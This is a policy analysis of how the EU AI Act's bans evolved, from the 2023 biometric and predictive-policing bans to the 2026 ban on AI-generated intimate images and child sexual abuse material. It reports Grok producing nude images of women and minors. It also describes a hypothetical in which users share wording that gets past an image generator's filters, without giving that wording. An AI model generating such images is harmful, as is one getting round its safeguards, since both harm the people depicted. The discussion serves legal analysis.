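Parliament's ban on building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV caused little trouble. Spain reported in October that delegations in WP TELECOM were open to it, and Parliament's wording became law almost unchanged. The ban on biometric categorisation was more controversial, because Parliament wanted it to cover all sensitive or protected characteristics. Spain first suggested limiting it to political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, with an exception for police where the characteristic had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. In November it added trade union membership, philosophical beliefs and sexual life, but not race, which did not appear until the Council's December paper. The law includes race and drops the exception for links to a crime, but the ban does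 not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement, which leaves police considerable freedom.

### Whether police need these tools

Spain told the ambassadors in October that predictive policing and biometric categorisation were important tools for law enforcement. In November it defended the Act's wider exceptions for police, saying that police must be able to keep using AI in their "vital work". It gave no figures on crimes prevented or solved to support either claim, which makes its argument difficult to assess.

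The Commission later argued more fully in its guidelines that crime prediction can help authorities with few resources work efficiently and act earlier. It cited OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service uses to predict violent reoffending. It also acknowledged that historical crime data can reinforce existing biases and cause police to overlook an individual's circumstances.

Critics considered the Council's limited bans inadequate. EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) reports that 16 organisations appealed to the governments in late November 2023 to regulate police, migration and security uses of AI effectively. Their letter, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), argued that police AI disproportionately targets marginalised communities and warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" abusive surveillance. If the law forbids only the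 most extreme version of a practice, a police force can present everything else as approved.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, was equally critical after the deal. Its head of policy, Angela Müller, told Henning that the governments seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* called the result a partial version of the ban the organisation had campaigned for since 2021. But Fair Trials wrote this before the final text was available, so it could not compare the ban with the weaker wording the Council had proposed in December.

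The strength of the critics' warning about legitimacy depends on how well the high-risk rules work. A practice outside Article 5 can still violate other laws, including data protection and anti-discrimination law. The bargain also extended the high-risk rules to emotion recognition generally, including uses outside policing such as advertising. For police, however, Spain proposed registration in a non-public database with only limited information, and Belgium reported that the final deal preserved the Council's exceptions for law enforcement. People outside the police may therefore struggle to learn which systems a force uses, let alone challenge them.

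## The 2026 ban on AI-made sexual images

In 2023 the governments accepted Parliament's extra bans reluctantly and narrowed most of them. In early 2026 some governments asked for new bans themselves.

Their opportunity was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The proposal would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and would not change Article 5.

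Around the turn of the year, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors. Spain responded by proposing a ban in January, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), a Spanish government press release.

### What the governments asked for

Cyprus, which held the Council Presidency, asked for written comments on its second compromise text by 26 February. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the replies of 21 member states and, unlike the Council papers from 2021 to 2023, attributes each comment to a country.

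Spain, which called its proposal a "red line", wanted to ban AI systems that produce realistic images, audio or video of identifiable people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" without their explicit consent. The ban would apply only if the system had the objective or effect of making the scene look real, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Spain had borrowed much of this test from the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation. The words "otherwise private" made the draft very broad, and it might have covered a fake photograph of a politician in a hospital bed.

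France proposed two bans, one on systems "designed to" generate or alter sexually explicit content without consent, and one on systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, and that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers the spread of such material rather than its production. A ban in Article 5 could stop such systems from reaching the market.

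The French draft had a weakness, because Grok is a general chatbot and its developer could have replied that nobody designed it to undress people. Spain's reference to effects avoided this problem, but Spain had not proposed a separate ban on child sexual abuse material.

Ireland wanted to cover both kinds of material and asked for careful drafting. Belgium and Slovenia also supported the idea, though Belgium did not want it to delay the Omnibus and Slovenia warned against duplicating other EU laws. Finland opposed adding bans at this stage because it feared they would push adoption of the Omnibus closer to August, when companies needed to know which high-risk rules applied to them.

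### The Council's text and Parliament's

Cyprus included both bans in the Council's text, and Coreper approved the text as a negotiating mandate on 13 March, just over two weeks after the deadline for comments. Parliament adopted its version later that month, and the first trilogue took place on 26 March. The table compares the two mandates with the law.

| Element | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Law |
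|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in Article 5(1) | (ba) and (bb) | (ha) | (ba) and (bb) |
| Intimate material | Realistic images, video, audio or similar | Realistic images or video | Realistic images, video, audio or similar |
| Person shown | Identifiable | Identifiable | Identifiable |
| Consent | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit | Consent, without further conditions | Same as the Council |
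| Child sexual abuse material | Separate ban | No separate ban | Separate ban |
| Safeguards expected of general systems | Effective | Effective | Reasonable and adequate |

The Council's version covered any system "capable of" generating the material, but defined the term too narrowly to cover every good image generator. A system counted if generating the material was its intended purpose. It also counted if it lacked effective safeguards and the material was a foreseeable and reproducible result that users could obtain without significant technical changes.

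Parliament put the safeguards in an exemption instead. Its ban did not apply to companies that had effective measures to prevent such images and kept guarding against misuse after release. In court, a company relying on an exemption may have to prove that its safeguards work, whereas under the Council's wording an authority would probably have had to prove that they did not.

### From the April draft to the deal

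By 17 April the negotiators had agreed to cover both kinds of material and to keep the bans narrow enough to exclude harmless systems. In the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), Cyprus presented a compromise text to the ambassadors and asked whether they could be flexible enough to accept it. It told them that the text reflected the Council's original wording well.

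Cyprus had kept the basic structure but made the bans easier for companies to comply with. Safeguards now had to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with "adequate" in brackets as a possible replacement for "effective". Cyprus had also removed the word "capable", so the ban covered systems that generate or manipulate the material, rather than any system capable of doing so.

Another bracketed passage would have limited the ban on using these systems to intentional use where the conduct or the user fell outside two EU directives, one on child sexual abuse and the other on violence against women. The second condition would have excluded some of the worst conduct from the AI Act because that conduct was already a crime. The legislators abandoned that approach. In the preamble of the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, they accepted that the same conduct may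 breach both the AI Act and criminal law, as long as member states respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence.

The second trilogue, on 28 April, was supposed to settle the bans along with four other topics. A disagreement about product safety law delayed the deal, according to commentary on Mondaq, and the negotiators finished in the early hours of 7 May. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the later changes as mainly technical, so the final text is a good guide to what the negotiators agreed.

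The Council got its stricter wording on consent. Posting a holiday photo does not count as agreeing to a nude version of it. If providers, the companies that develop or supply AI systems, intend their system to make intimate images of real people, they must build in a suitable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The preamble also allows doctors to use such images for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

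To fall under the ban, an image must realistically show an identifiable person, but the body need not be accurate. Someone's face on an invented naked body is enough. The ban excludes cartoonish pictures, as well as realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. An app that puts a colleague in a bikini is therefore probably outside the ban, even if the result is humiliating. The ban also excludes edits to an existing intimate image, such as adjusting its brightness, that neither make it more revealing nor change the sexual activity shown.

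The ban on child sexual abuse material applies whether or not there is consent or an identifiable victim. It uses the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and, according to the preamble, covers wholly synthetic material. It makes an exception where national law recognises a defence, for example for police investigating a crime. After April, the legislators added to the preamble that the exception can include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's safeguards. This addition was important because a company can hardly check that its safeguards work without such testing.

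### Who can claim the ban

La Moncloa announced that the EU had agreed to the ban "at the proposal of the Government of Spain", with French support. Parliament can also claim credit for the ban. It had voted for its own version before the first trilogue, and its press release on the final vote put the ban on "nudifier" apps in the headline.

Spain, which made its proposal in January, has the better claim to having started the process in the Council. Coreper approved the Council's version five days before Parliament's committees voted on theirs, but the two clauses differ so much that Parliament's members probably did not simply copy the Council's.

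The wording of the final text draws most heavily on the Council's March mandate. It includes a separate ban on child sexual abuse material, as France and Ireland requested, and omits Spain's harm test and reference to private contexts. Parliament's clearest contribution is the preamble's assurance that companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images.

The ban also helped supporters of the Omnibus politically. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by digital rights groups, criticised the deal for weakening the AI Act. Politicians who voted to postpone the high-risk rules could point out that they had also voted to protect women and children.

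### What the law now bans

Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two new points of Article 5(1). Both cover selling, supplying and using AI systems that generate or manipulate certain material:

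- Point (ba) concerns realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent.
- Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, including live performances.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enforce the bans. Victims can complain to them or go directly to court.

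On 2 December 2026, when the bans began to apply, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, so they are not the first cases under the new bans. They may reduce the spread of the apps faster than the bans do, because many people find the apps through app stores and search engines, and a small developer outside the EU is hard to fine.

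The amendment does not appear to have changed the older bans. The Commission had proposed no changes to Article 5, and the Council of the European Union's April table contains only the new bans and the paragraphs defining their limits. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, also describes two additions to the article.

### An image generator with weak filters

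Suppose a company runs a general image generator on its website. Its filters block requests for nude pictures of real people, but users find wording that gets past the filters and share it online.

The company did not intend its system to make these pictures, so the first question is whether they are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Once the trick is public, they almost certainly are. In the April draft, Cyprus said that a result can be reproducible even if it takes special prompts or repeated attempts. The final preamble omits this sentence, but the legislators still expect companies to anticipate that users may get round safeguards without making significant technical changes.

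Whether the system is legal then depends on its safeguards. One successful trick does not prove them inadequate, because no filter is perfect. But a company that learns of the trick and does nothing for weeks will struggle to defend itself, since the law also requires it to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The answer may differ if the company has released the model for anyone to download. The company cannot fix copies on other people's computers. The legislators wrote that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the company distributes the system, and they gave open-source releases as an example. This is realistic, but it leaves a gap, because the company can do least about the copies that are easiest to misuse. If someone retrains the model to undress people in images and sells it as an app, that person is supplying a system intended for a banned purpose.

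A business also violates the ban if it deliberately bypasses a generator's filters to make sexual images of a real person, even if the generator is legal. The business does not violate the ban if the system produces such an image by accident, or if the business uses a poorly protected system to draw landscapes. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image is mainly a matter for criminal law.

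The earlier drafts would have treated the company differently. Under France's draft, the company would probably not have broken the ban, because it did not design the generator for this purpose. Spain's might have banned the generator even with excellent filters, because the draft had no defence for companies that had taken precautions.

### How good is "adequate"?

One objection to the final wording is that a company can face a fine of 7% of its turnover without knowing how well its filters must work, because the law sets no acceptable failure rate. "Adequate" also sounds weaker than "effective", the word both original mandates used, and a company could argue that its safeguards were adequate even though they often failed.

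The legislators partly explained in the preamble which preventive measures are adequate. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating the material. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A company therefore needs evidence that its measures work, and cannot justify an ineffective filter by showing that its competitors' filters are no better.

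But "sufficiently" is no more precise than "adequate". The legislators had a good reason to avoid a fixed number, because safeguards and the methods of defeating them both change quickly. As a result, regulators and courts will have to decide how many failures are too many, and companies had to comply before anyone had done so. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans began to apply and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027.
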